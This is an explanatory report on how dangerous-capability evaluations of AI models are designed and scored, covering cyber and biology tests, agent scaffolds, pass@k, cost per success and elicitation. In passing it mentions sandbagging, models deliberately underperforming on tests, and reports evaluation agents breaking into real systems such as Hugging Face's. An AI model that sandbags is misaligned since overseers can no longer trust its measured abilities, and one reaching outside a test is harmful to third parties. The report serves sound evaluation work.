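# Tools, Repeated Attempts and pass@k in Dangerous-Capability Evaluations

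## What these tests measure, and what surrounds the model

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or making a biological weapon. Developers, government institutes and specialist firms run these tests, many of them before a model's release. In most cyber tests the model works as an agent, running commands, reading the results and deciding what to do next, sometimes for hours. The evaluators decide which tools it has, how long it may run and how many times it may try.

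Those decisions can change the score substantially. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, and Irregular, a security company, gives a hypothetical example. A model that succeeds 5% of the time with a limit of 2 million tokens (word fragments) might succeed 30% of the time with a limit of 50 million. If a developer's policy required stronger safeguards at 20%, the same model on the same tasks would need them only under the higher limit. In AISI's own testing, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the institute raised the limit from 10 to 50 million tokens.

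### What the result is for

A high score on hard tasks does not by itself show that a model is dangerous. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reserves the term "dangerous capability" for a capability that "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Someone who gets a good explanation of uranium enrichment from a model still has no centrifuges. But if a model can write working attack code, an attacker no longer needs to be skilled, and lack of skill may have been the only obstacle.

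Developers test their own models and hire outside firms to test them. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the company's work as stress-testing future models for the leading laboratories before deployment. Governments also test models. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, have worked on a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download.

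Developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-6.2 in November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, groups its evaluations by the capability threshold each one informs (the level of ability at which the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards). Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in one internal test using recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, the larger version, GPT-6.2 Astra, ran code of its own choosing on the target in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for the older GPT-6 Astra. Irregular found that the new model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems, though no model solved the 15 hardest challenges. OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity and tightened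 the default restrictions, accepting that this would make the model less useful for permitted security work.

A developer can also respond to a test result by keeping its existing safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones, and Anthropic released it with the biological safeguards it already used on two earlier models. A developer can instead delay a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before each stage, from training to public release, and cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

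### Kinds of cyber test

The simplest agentic test is the capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a security puzzle. The task's designer hides a string, the flag, inside deliberately vulnerable software, and the agent should be able to reach it only by finding and exploiting the weakness. A program checks whether the submitted string matches the flag. Yan's *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes Cybench, a benchmark of 40 such tasks from four hacking competitions. Depending on the task, the first human team to solve it took between 2 minutes and 25 hours.

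Vulnerability benchmarks use flaws from real software. Evaluators can give the agent only the code, which simulates searching for an unreported flaw, or add a description or the official fix, which simulates an attacker working from public information. A program can usually check the outcome, though the check is more complicated than comparing two strings. In CyberGym, one of the benchmarks Yan covers, the agent writes an input meant to trigger a known memory bug. The grader runs the software on that input before and after the fix, and the agent succeeds if the old version crashes and the new one runs cleanly. In CVE-Bench, a grader monitors a web application for any of eight outcomes, such as a new file in a set location or a login with administrator rights.

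A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent must chain many steps of an attack. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers two, a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Programs can check success here too and record milestones along the way, so an agent that completes 20 of 32 steps scores higher than one that never leaves the first machine. In most ranges, the designers plant a route through the network. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) introduced Zero Energy, a range with no planted route, where the agent has to find a way through a network whose design had passed a security review.

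### Kinds of biology test

Biology tests rarely have anything as easy to check as a flag. The closest equivalent is a question set with fixed options, where a program can compare the model's choices with the answer key. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists a multi-select test of this type on troubleshooting failed virology laboratory work. It also lists ProtocolQA Open-Ended, a test on laboratory procedures with free-text answers. A person, or a second model with a marking scheme, has to judge whether each answer would work. The addendum also includes prediction tasks, such as predicting whether a modified virus shell will package its contents. A program can mark those if the evaluators have the laboratory measurements.

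Agentic design tasks give the model tools and an open problem. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of EUREKA-Bench, in which the model develops a new method for a prediction problem in computational biology. A program can check the method's accuracy on held-out data; OpenAI grades the novelty of the approach separately. In another test, the outside firm Sequitur Research asked GPT-6.2 Astra, in simulation, to modify the DNA of three benign organisms and to design a way of checking its own findings. A program can confirm that a simulated step ran, but experts need to judge whether the plan would work in a real lab.

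Human trials measure how much AI helps people. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as people with only the internet. Writing a protocol does not show that someone can carry it out, and a laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect of AI on completing the full sequence of work. That trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones.

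Trials with experts are harder still to score. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of one in which all the results were human estimates. Expert teams used Claude Mythos 5.2, and graders marked their reports. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but the graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without it.

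### One attempt, step by step

A toy CTF illustrates a single run. An evaluator prepares an isolated computer (the environment) with one file, note.txt, which contains the line synt{grn_ng_sbhe}. The flag is that line with every letter moved 13 places along the alphabet.

The run begins with a prompt stating that a flag is hidden in the current folder, that flags have the form flag{...}, and that the model has two tools, one for running commands and one for submitting an answer. A language model only produces text, so a program called the scaffold has to act on what it writes. The scaffold turns the model into an agent by looping between the model's output and its tools and by managing its memory.

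1. The model writes that it will look at the folder, and adds a request to run the command `ls`. This request is the tool call.
2. The scaffold recognises the request, runs the command in the environment and gets back the name note.txt, the tool result. It adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again.
3. The model asks to read the file, and the scaffold returns the scrambled line.
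4. The model guesses that someone has shifted the letters and asks to run a short script that shifts them back. The result is flag{tea_at_four}.
5. The model calls the submission tool with that string. A scoring program compares it with the stored flag and records a 1. Any other string would have earned a 0.

That is one attempt: one run at a task from a fresh start. Papers also call it a trajectory, rollout or sample.

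According to Yan, Cybench's scaffold stopped an unguided agent after 15 steps and kept only the original prompt and the last three exchanges in memory. The toy task fits comfortably within these limits, but in a longer task the agent could lose a password it had found five steps earlier, and the evaluators would record a failure.

Evaluators can also cap time, money or tokens. A token budget limits the text a model may read and write in one attempt, and it matters which tokens count toward it. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, counted input, output and the model's reasoning. Suppose the toy prompt is 500 tokens long, and each model output and each tool result adds 100. The finished conversation is 1,200 tokens long. But the model rereads the conversation from the start at each of its four calls, so an evaluator who counts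 the input and output of every call gets 3,600. After 100 rounds of the same size, the conversation would be about 20,000 tokens long and the count would exceed one million, so a budget of tens of millions of tokens is smaller than it sounds.

A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. To let an attempt continue past that limit, evaluators use context compaction, which replaces the older part of the attempt with a summary. McFadyen and colleagues triggered compaction at 130,000 tokens, and the smallest context window among their models was 200,000. The model wrote the summary itself, so it lost any detail it left out unless it could find that detail again.

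Submission rules also vary. An agent may get one guess at the flag or many, and it may or may not learn whether a guess was right. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per attempt. Under one condition, the model learned only that its answer had been saved. Under the other, it received oracle feedback, meaning that it was told during the attempt whether its answer was correct. A real attacker often gets such feedback by seeing whether a break-in worked, but someone following a biological protocol may wait weeks for it.

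In this report, the harness is everything around the model in a test: scaffold, tools, environment, limits, submission rules and scoring. Usage varies elsewhere. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "evaluation harness" for the system that runs and grades the tests, and "agent harness" for the scaffold alone. It also calls an attempt a "trial".

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. It includes building the harness, choosing prompts, tools and budgets, and removing refusals. AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards disabled because evaluators can't tell whether a model could attack a network if it refuses to try. Evaluators can always try further elicitation. McFadyen and colleagues kept their methods deliberately simple, and they present their results as a lower bound on what such methods can elicit.

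### More attempts and longer attempts

Model outputs vary from run to run, so evaluators usually have the model attempt each task several times. They can score the results in more than one way.

Pass@1 is the probability that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over tasks. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, also averaged over tasks; the formula for estimating it properly comes later. Consensus@k is the score when the most frequent of k sampled answers is submitted. If the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is D and five attempts give B, B, B, D and A, the pass@1 estimate is one in five. The question counts as solved under pass@5 but as failed under consensus@5, where the submitted answer is B.

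Pass@k is suitable when someone can tell which attempt worked. This is easy in a CTF, but working out which of five competing laboratory protocols works may be the hardest part of the job.

Evaluators can add parallel compute by running more attempts, or serial compute by letting each attempt run longer. With 50 million tokens, an evaluator can run 25 attempts of 2 million each or a single attempt of 50 million, at roughly the same cost. The short attempts give the agent 25 chances at a lucky first idea. The long attempt lets it follow an idea through, notice a mistake and go back, and some tasks need more steps than 2 million tokens will cover. The 5% and 30% in AISI's illustration refer to serial compute.

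An error in setting up the test environment can matter as much as any of these choices. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that both models reached the end of Zero Energy in every completed run, 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. But a setup error had given the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. The perfect scores are therefore good evidence about an attacker who already has a foothold inside the network, but much weaker evidence about one who starts outside.

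Published comparisons often change the model and the scaffold together. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark of simulated attacks, tested GPT-5.5 inside OpenAI's Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 inside Anthropic's Claude Code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has no scaffold of its own, also ran inside Claude Code.

Every agent had the same attack tools, a two-hour timeout and a limit of 150 steps for web tasks or 500 for the longer ones, and the headline figure is pass@3. If DeepSeek's model scores lower in such a table, part of the gap may come from running in a scaffold built for another company's model. Anthropic likewise says that evaluating an agent means evaluating "the harness and the model working together". The GPT-5.5 result is for the model running in Codex, with those tools, those limits and three attempts.

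## Deciding what the score must show

Developers' safety policies tie decisions about release and safeguards to capability thresholds. An evaluator should read the threshold before choosing tasks or counting attempts, because its wording limits what counts as evidence.

### How the policies word their thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks that now keep attackers from working at scale. It could do this by automating either whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations.

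Critical is much more demanding. A model with tools reaches it if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and write working attacks on them (zero-day exploits). It also reaches Critical if, given only a general goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish.

A model at High needs strong safeguards before release. A model at Critical also needs them during development, and the framework calls for halting further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. A false alarm at Critical could therefore stop development unnecessarily, while a missed capability could leave a dangerous model in a poorly protected research environment.

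Each phrase affects the choice of tasks. Capture-the-flag tasks run on deliberately vulnerable software, so solving them is weak evidence about hardened targets. If an evaluator gave the agent a hint, the run does not show what the model can do without human help. The word "many" means the agent must succeed on several different systems. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, calls the High cyber threshold vague and objects to the word "automating", because AI might greatly strengthen human hackers before it automates their work. A test in which the agent works alone would not measure how much it helps human hackers.

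A model reaches OpenAI's High level in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, relative to someone with the tools available in 2021. Counting solved tasks doesn't directly measure this difference between people, though a human trial with a control group can come close. A model reaches the Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it can run the whole engineering cycle through connected equipment without human intervention.

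OpenAI was still applying the cyber definitions in September 2026, when it classified its model Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026). The definitions may change soon, because OpenAI announced in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it would revise the framework to connect its safeguards across training and deployment.

Anthropic calls its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel ones CB-2. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy behind them as voluntary, and the company has changed it several times, publishing version 3.0 in February 2026 and version 3.1 in April. By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' policies, attributes a revision of CB-2 to version 3.3 and describes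 the new definition as more specific. If a system card from February and one from September both place a model below CB-2, they may be using different definitions.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It also sets alert thresholds, which a model should reach in testing before it reaches the critical level, so that the company has time to respond.

### Elicitation and safety margins

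Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's tests should also approximate everything that the attacker in the company's threat model (its account of who might cause harm and how) could get out of the model. OpenAI specifies the most capable settings, the best scaffolds available at the time and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. If the company plans to release the model's weights, evaluators should also fine-tune it, because attackers could. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, since people go on improving scaffolds after the test.

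This clause doesn't specify the number of attempts or the token budget. Two teams could both follow it and report very different scores if one gave the model a single attempt at each task and the other gave it thirty. They have to take the missing numbers from the threat model.

OpenAI builds in a margin at two points. First, it sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. These are levels of performance which suggest that a model may have crossed the real threshold. An internal body, the Safety Advisory Group, then reviews the results and can ask for deeper work, such as expert testing or laboratory studies. Second, according to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document written to meet Californian and European law, OpenAI has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence.

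The margin is only as reliable as the tests behind it. If a token budget that is too small keeps the model's score below the indicative threshold, the score won't trigger a closer look.

### Showing that a model can, and showing that it cannot

One valid success can show that a model has a capability. If an agent breaks into a hardened browser once in 200 attempts, and the evaluators confirm that it used a genuine route, the model can break into that browser. The evaluators can use the other 199 attempts to estimate how reliable and expensive the attack is.

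Failures are harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, but it may also have lacked a tool, run out of tokens or refused. It may have been unlucky, since a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts fails ten times in a row about 60% of the time. It may also have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Under OpenAI's framework, evaluators should respond to sandbagging by either finding an elicitation method that overcomes it or assuming a conservative upper bound on what the model could have scored.

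To show that a model lacks a capability, evaluators need strong elicitation, enough attempts and an estimate of what they could still have missed. The statistical part of that estimate, the upper bound on the success rate after zero successes, accounts only for bad luck. A hundred failures in a harness without a debugger are good evidence about what the model can do in that harness, but much weaker evidence about what it could do for an attacker who has a debugger.

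Whether a single success is enough also depends on the threshold. It may be enough for a claim such as "this model can attack this system", but it does not establish that a model can break into many critical systems at every level of severity, which is one of the two routes to OpenAI's Critical level.

Many tests use a proxy, an easier task related to the dangerous one. This reverses the asymmetry, so failing is more informative than passing. OpenAI acknowledges that some of its evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. For example, if a well-elicited model cannot answer written questions about fixing failed virology experiments that any competent virologist could answer, it probably can't guide a novice through the work. If it answers them all, nobody yet knows whether a novice using the model would succeed in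 the lab.

Once models pass a proxy, developers can no longer use it as evidence of safety, but they have not yet shown that the models are dangerous. OpenAI was in roughly this position in August 2026, when it wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this assessment was preliminary and that the company had not classified the model as Critical. The classification of 1 September was a stronger claim, and OpenAI made it only after further benchmarks and expert-led tests. The August statement was enough to justify pausing work that did not meet tighter security rules, but it would have been weak evidence that Astra had critical cyber capabilities.

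Before a test starts, its designers should write down which claim it can support. If they want to rule out a capability, spending money on better tools and more attempts strengthens the conclusion. If they want to show that a capability exists, they may do better to stop at the first success and spend the rest of the budget on confirming it.

### From the attacker to the metric

The right measure depends partly on how many tries the attacker in the threat model gets. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl et al., 2025) distinguishes two kinds of environment. In a non-stateful environment, the attacker can reset everything and start again, or work on many identical copies. For example, someone taking apart a program on their own computer can retry as often as they like. In a stateful environment, earlier actions leave traces that affect later ones. A login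 page may lock the account after several wrong passwords, and a clumsy attack on a database may lead the site to block the attacker's address.

Wei and colleagues set the number of attempts to one in stateful environments, which is a useful simplification but too strict for a login page that allows five guesses. The target's defences matter more than the technique, since password guessing appears among their examples of both stateful and stateless environments. An evaluator should ask how many failed attempts the particular target would allow.

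A short calculation shows how much detection matters. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt has probability d of alerting the defenders, which ends the attack. If neither happens, the attacker tries again. Each try therefore ends the contest in success with probability p and in detection with probability (1 − p)d, so the chance of eventual success is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

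If nobody ever notices a failure, d is 0 and the result is 1, so a patient attacker always gets in and only the cost matters. If every failure raises the alarm, d is 1 and the result is p, which is pass@1. If each failure has a 10% chance of being detected, a model that succeeds 5% of the time gets in before detection about 34% of the time, and one that succeeds 30% of the time does so about 81% of the time. Spending more money would not raise either figure. The formula assumes that p stays the same across tries, which overstates the attacker's chances if each failure leads the defenders to tighten security.

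Attackers can partly escape these limits by practising. Wei and colleagues describe an attacker who gathers information about a target, builds a copy and improves the agent on that copy before making one real attempt. For this attacker, an evaluator needs two figures. Pass@k on the copy shows whether the agent can find a working attack, and the finished attack's success rate on a fresh, defended target shows whether it still works outside the copy.

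Attackers can also move on to another victim. A criminal who tries once to break into each of 1,000 similar companies, with a 1% chance of success each time, should expect about ten break-ins. The natural measure here is pass@1 multiplied by the number of targets.

Attackers must also be able to recognise a success. Wei and colleagues point out that this is easy in much of cybersecurity, because the attacker either gains access or doesn't. But someone with ten laboratory protocols, two of which would work, may be unable to tell which two. Picking one at random gives a 20% chance of success, the same as the average single attempt, and producing a hundred more protocols at the same success rate would not help. In that case, pass@k overstates the threat, and evaluators should report pass@1 or the score under a selection method the attacker could use, such as voting.

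Some operations require every attempt to succeed. An intruder who must take over ten machines in turn without raising an alarm, and who succeeds at each takeover 90% of the time, will succeed at all ten only about 35% of the time, even though pass@10 would be almost 100%. The right measure here is the probability that all k attempts succeed, which some papers write as pass^k. It suits part of OpenAI's cyber scale, where the examples for Tier 2 (which corresponds to High) include consistency in operations, either to scale up damage or to avoid discovery.

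| The attacker's situation | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| One try, and failure closes the way in | pass@1 on a defended target |
| A few tries before a lockout; success is obvious | pass@k, with k set to the tries allowed |
| A private copy to attack at leisure; success is obvious | pass@k for large k, and cost per success |
| Many similar victims, one try at each | pass@1 times the number of victims |
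| No way to tell which attempt worked | pass@1, or the score after a realistic selection step |
| Any single failure ruins the operation | success on all k attempts |

One set of attempts can often provide the scores for several rows. If an evaluator runs each task 20 times and publishes every result, readers can work out pass@1 and pass@10 and estimate all-k success. A published pass@10 alone doesn't let them work out the other two.

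### What a success costs

In the third row of the table, the attacker can retry freely and is limited by money. For this case, Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. Irregular sells evaluations and stands to gain if developers buy more elaborate ones, but the arithmetic is easy to check.

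Suppose each break-in attempt costs an attacker $10. With a model that succeeds 5% of the time, the attacker needs 20 attempts on average, so a success costs $200. With a model that succeeds 30% of the time, a success costs about $33. The 20% threshold in AISI's example would separate these two models, but the difference of about $167 would matter little to a criminal who expects to earn $50,000 from the break-in.

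These are averages, and an attacker may need to spend more. At a 5% success rate, 20 attempts give about a 64% chance of at least one success. To be 95% sure of one, the attacker would need 59 attempts, or $590. At a 30% success rate, nine attempts are enough, or $90.

Irregular reports two results from its own cyber challenges. In one, a model had to exploit the incorrect use of a cryptographic scheme. It succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. In the other, a model had to move through a network and exploit a known flaw. It succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 per run, or $965 per success. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat such challenges as practically solved, which seems right if the attacker can retry unnoticed.

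Irregular does not give the number of runs behind these rates. The 4.16% rate could be one success in 24 runs, in which case a second success would have cut the figure from $965 to about $480.

The cost per success also depends on when the evaluator ends an attempt. In the network challenge, successful runs cost $7.15 on average because the agent stopped when it reached the goal, while failures ran on towards a limit of 1,000 steps. If every success had come before its attempt had cost $15, an attacker who abandoned attempts at that point would pay about $350 per success instead of $965. Irregular warns that results under a fixed step limit reflect an arbitrary boundary as well as the model's ability, and suggests basing the cutoff on what the relevant attackers could afford.

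The cost per success can change even when a model's ability does not. Irregular gives the example of a model that can do nothing new but runs 100 times more cheaply, so an attack that cost $100,000 now costs $1,000, even though the success rate is the same. But prices date quickly, so Irregular recommends publishing token counts alongside dollar figures.

The measure is undefined when there are no successes, because it divides by their number. Irregular asks evaluators to state how much they spent before stopping, since a task still unsolved after $10,000 of attempts is very different from one abandoned after $2. It also regards the step from no successes to one as a likely capability threshold, but that step can be an effect of the sample size. If an evaluator had run Irregular's own cryptography challenge only 20 times, a model with a true success rate of 1.7% would have failed every time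 in about 71% of such tests.

Pooling different tasks can also hide a failure. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at an easy task and ten at a hard one, at $10 per attempt. If it solves the easy task five times and never solves the hard one, the pooled cost is $40 per success, even though $100 of attempts at the hard task produced no solution. Evaluators should calculate the cost separately for each task.

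The figure can be badly misleading when detection has serious consequences. Irregular excludes operations by skilled groups, often working for states, against a specific live system, where a failed attempt may warn the defenders or cause a political crisis. In the earlier example with a 10% chance of detection, the model that succeeds 5% of the time is detected before it gets in about two times in three, which the $200 average does not show.

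The cost of human work is also easy to leave out. If an operator spends an hour preparing each attempt and checking its output, and that hour costs $100, a $10 attempt really costs $110. At a 5% success rate, each success then costs $2,200 on average, including $2,000 in wages. An attacker who has already built good tools may pay less than the evaluators did, and one who cannot reproduce the harness will pay more. Irregular recommends a buffer for such differences.

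### Whether capability is risk

Even a well-chosen measure describes only what a model can do. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, object that researchers often present benchmark success as direct evidence of risk. Risk assessment normally involves identifying a hazard and estimating how often it will occur and what its consequences will be. A benchmark identifies the hazard and helps estimate its frequency, since attackers are more likely to adopt a tool that works. It doesn't measure whether the tool would save them money, let them attack more people at once or get past defences, nor does it measure how much harm they would do.

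Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022 and language models write fluent phishing emails very cheaply. An industry group saw attacks climb until March 2023 and then drop suddenly, which it attributed to the closure of a free service for registering web addresses. If losing free addresses could cause that drop, writing the emails was probably never the bottleneck. Lukošiūtė and Swanda add that some scammers may make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, a benchmark that measures how convincing emails are would test the wrong skill.

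This is a strong argument against reading a success rate as a probability of harm, but a weaker argument that the tests are unnecessary. The phishing figures are several years old and concern models that wrote text, while current agents can carry out attacks themselves. In July 2026, agents running one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic then found that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. These incidents show that the kinds of abilities measured in tests can carry over to real networks. They are not evidence that criminals have adopted such agents, so the question about frequency remains open.

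Developers have a partial answer. In a footnote to its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI argues that entirely new risks may require safeguards against harms that have never happened. Past crime statistics can't settle such cases. Under the framework, OpenAI also tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, which CSIS's definition of a dangerous capability requires too. And a capability test can make the rest of the assessment unnecessary, because if a model really cannot carry out an attack, nobody needs to estimate how often criminals would use it to do so.

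OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company also estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, using market analyses and monitoring after release as well as tests. But its risk tiers describe what a model can do, without giving probabilities.

OpenAI's two documents illustrate the objection. They define the highest cyber level in nearly identical terms. But the *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the later document includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI therefore has to use the same test result to judge harms that differ in size by a factor of a hundred or more, and it cannot tell from the score which of them to expect.

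Reporting cost per success fits Lukošiūtė and Swanda's recommendations better than their paper's title suggests. They ask evaluators to include economic measures and to model attackers more realistically, and cost per success is a step towards both. It helps show whether an attack would be cheap enough to attract criminals and to repeat at scale. Estimating the damage also requires knowing who would use the model, against whom, and how well the victims could recover.

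## Choosing the tools and the agent scaffold

Once evaluators know which claim the score must support, they can build the agent. A failed attempt is evidence about the model only if the harness did not cause the failure, so evaluators can choose each part of the harness based on which failures it prevents.

### Which failures each part prevents

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI agents, published guidelines on elicitation in March 2024. At a minimum, METR wants the agent to be able to reason in writing before it acts, use a command line and read the output, and manage tasks that are too long for its context window.

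A command line lets the model run code instead of predicting what the code would do. Without one, it has to do long calculations in text, where mistakes are easy, and it can't test a program before submitting it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, gives an example from outside security. It describes a setup in which the model could run its own code while playing ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The model wrote map readers, search programs and route planners for individual games. In one maze game, it also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened.

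Domain tools, such as debuggers in cyber tests, prevent failures in which the model knows what to examine but has no way to examine it. If the agent can install software itself, as it could in the experiments of Wei and colleagues, a missing tool may delay it rather than make it fail the task. But if a tool solves the hard part of the task by itself, the score no longer measures the model's contribution. Similarly, Wei and colleagues excluded outside help because it would obscure whether the model had added to the risk.

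Internet access makes up for missing or outdated knowledge by letting the agent look up the manual for an unfamiliar program or download a package. But the agent may also find a published solution, which is a serious problem with tasks from public competitions, and it may reach real systems that have nothing to do with the test. Evaluators can avoid much of this risk by copying manuals and packages into the isolated environment. Search may matter more in biology tests, because much of the useful knowledge is in research papers. Web tools also cause failures. METR's examples include a browsing tool that misreads pages and online services that block anything resembling a bot.

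Memory and compaction prevent the agent from repeating work or losing earlier findings. The summary produced by compaction has to be selective, because one that keeps too much soon fills the context window again.

Agents also get stuck. Wei and colleagues' agents often repeated the same command, and giving them more rounds helped little. Evaluators break such loops with planning prompts, which are instructions to review progress or choose a strategy before acting, and sub-agents, which are separate calls to the model with their own instructions. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes a simple scaffold, ReAct, which works like the one in the toy CTF. Triframe, a more elaborate scaffold, has an advisor sub-agent that works on strategy before every action.

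Some models complete part of a task and suggest that someone else do the rest, or wait for a confirmation that will never come. Others submit an unchecked answer with most of their token budget unused. Adding a sentence to the prompt is sometimes enough to fix these problems. For early submission, METR suggests that the scaffold show the agent how many tokens remain and remind it to check its work.

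Submission rules can prevent formatting failures, such as a correct flag with a missing bracket. Wei and colleagues let the agent continue its attempt after a wrong flag and removed a tool that let it give up. Allowing many guesses is harmless when the flag is a long random string, but it would ruin a multiple-choice test. With four options, four guesses and feedback after each one, an agent could score 100% by guessing alone.

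Evaluators cannot look up how much each part of a scaffold contributes. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues tried to estimate how much scaffolds contribute, using a collection of agent test results called the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They call their work a first pass, and their data were too coarse to separate the components. For now, evaluators have to read failed attempts to find out which parts are missing.

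### Sorting the failures

METR's guidelines turn this reading into a procedure, which starts with sorting the failures into three categories.

- **Spurious failures** have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. A bug may have cut off the instructions, or the model may have refused on ethical grounds.
- **Real failures** have no obvious fix. The model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept or fail to use information from earlier in the attempt.
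- **Trade-offs** have a fix that helps on some tasks and may hurt on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but if the evaluators tell it to hurry, it may make mistakes elsewhere.

Spurious failures are not always easy to tell from real ones, and METR offers some tests. An attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct a spurious failure of behaviour. Such failures also tend to recur in the same direction. If a model always underestimates the difficulty of tasks, a line in the prompt may fix it, but if it sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates it, the problem is probably real.

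Evaluators first run the agent on a set of development tasks. They fix every spurious failure and try to reduce the others by improving the scaffold or training the model. They can stop when they have dealt with all the major types of failure, or when they have dealt with the top five and new types keep appearing.

Evaluators then run the agent on test tasks that they did not use for tuning, because tuning on them might have added hints that help with those tasks alone. Spurious failures can still appear at this stage, and evaluators should correct these but still count real failures as failures. To correct a spurious failure, they can fix the cause and run the task again, repair the attempt and let it continue, or count the attempt as a success.

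These corrections can change whether a score crosses a threshold. Suppose an agent solves 8 of 50 test tasks, or 16%. The evaluators read the 42 failures and find that six were refusals and four were crashes. They fix the causes and repeat those ten tasks, and the agent solves five, which raises the score to 26%. Counting all ten as successes would have raised it to 36%. With a threshold of 20%, as in AISI's illustration, the uncorrected score would be below the threshold and both corrected scores would be above it.

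Repeating the tasks gives the better estimate, because an agent that refused a task might have failed it anyway. Counting spurious failures as successes takes less work and is more cautious, so it suits a test meant to rule a capability out. If even the 36% were below the threshold, the tasks wouldn't need to be repeated.

METR also lists warning signs. Failure on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation. Widely varying scores on the same task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, suggest an ambiguous task, a crash or a lucky guess. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks suggests that the evaluators have overfitted the agent to the development tasks. If the score falls significantly after researchers exclude or repeat attempts, METR treats the drop as evidence that someone is gaming the evaluation. Every failed run should have a summary of what went wrong, so an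 outside reviewer can check how the failures were sorted by reading the transcripts.

When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation with this method, and it described its advice as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". Some of the advice is now dated. METR suggests GPT-4 as a reference model, and much of its list covers failures to follow simple instructions, which are less common in current models. Sorting the failures is still useful because it makes evaluators say why each attempt failed.

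More recent practice depends partly on what developers disclose. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, METR based its assessment on its own tests, the model's written reasoning and OpenAI's assertions about matters such as elicitation. Such assertions give evaluators information that they could not get by themselves but may be unable to verify. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* also calls for testing models at the upper limit of their abilities, and it treats finding that limit as an experimental task in itself.

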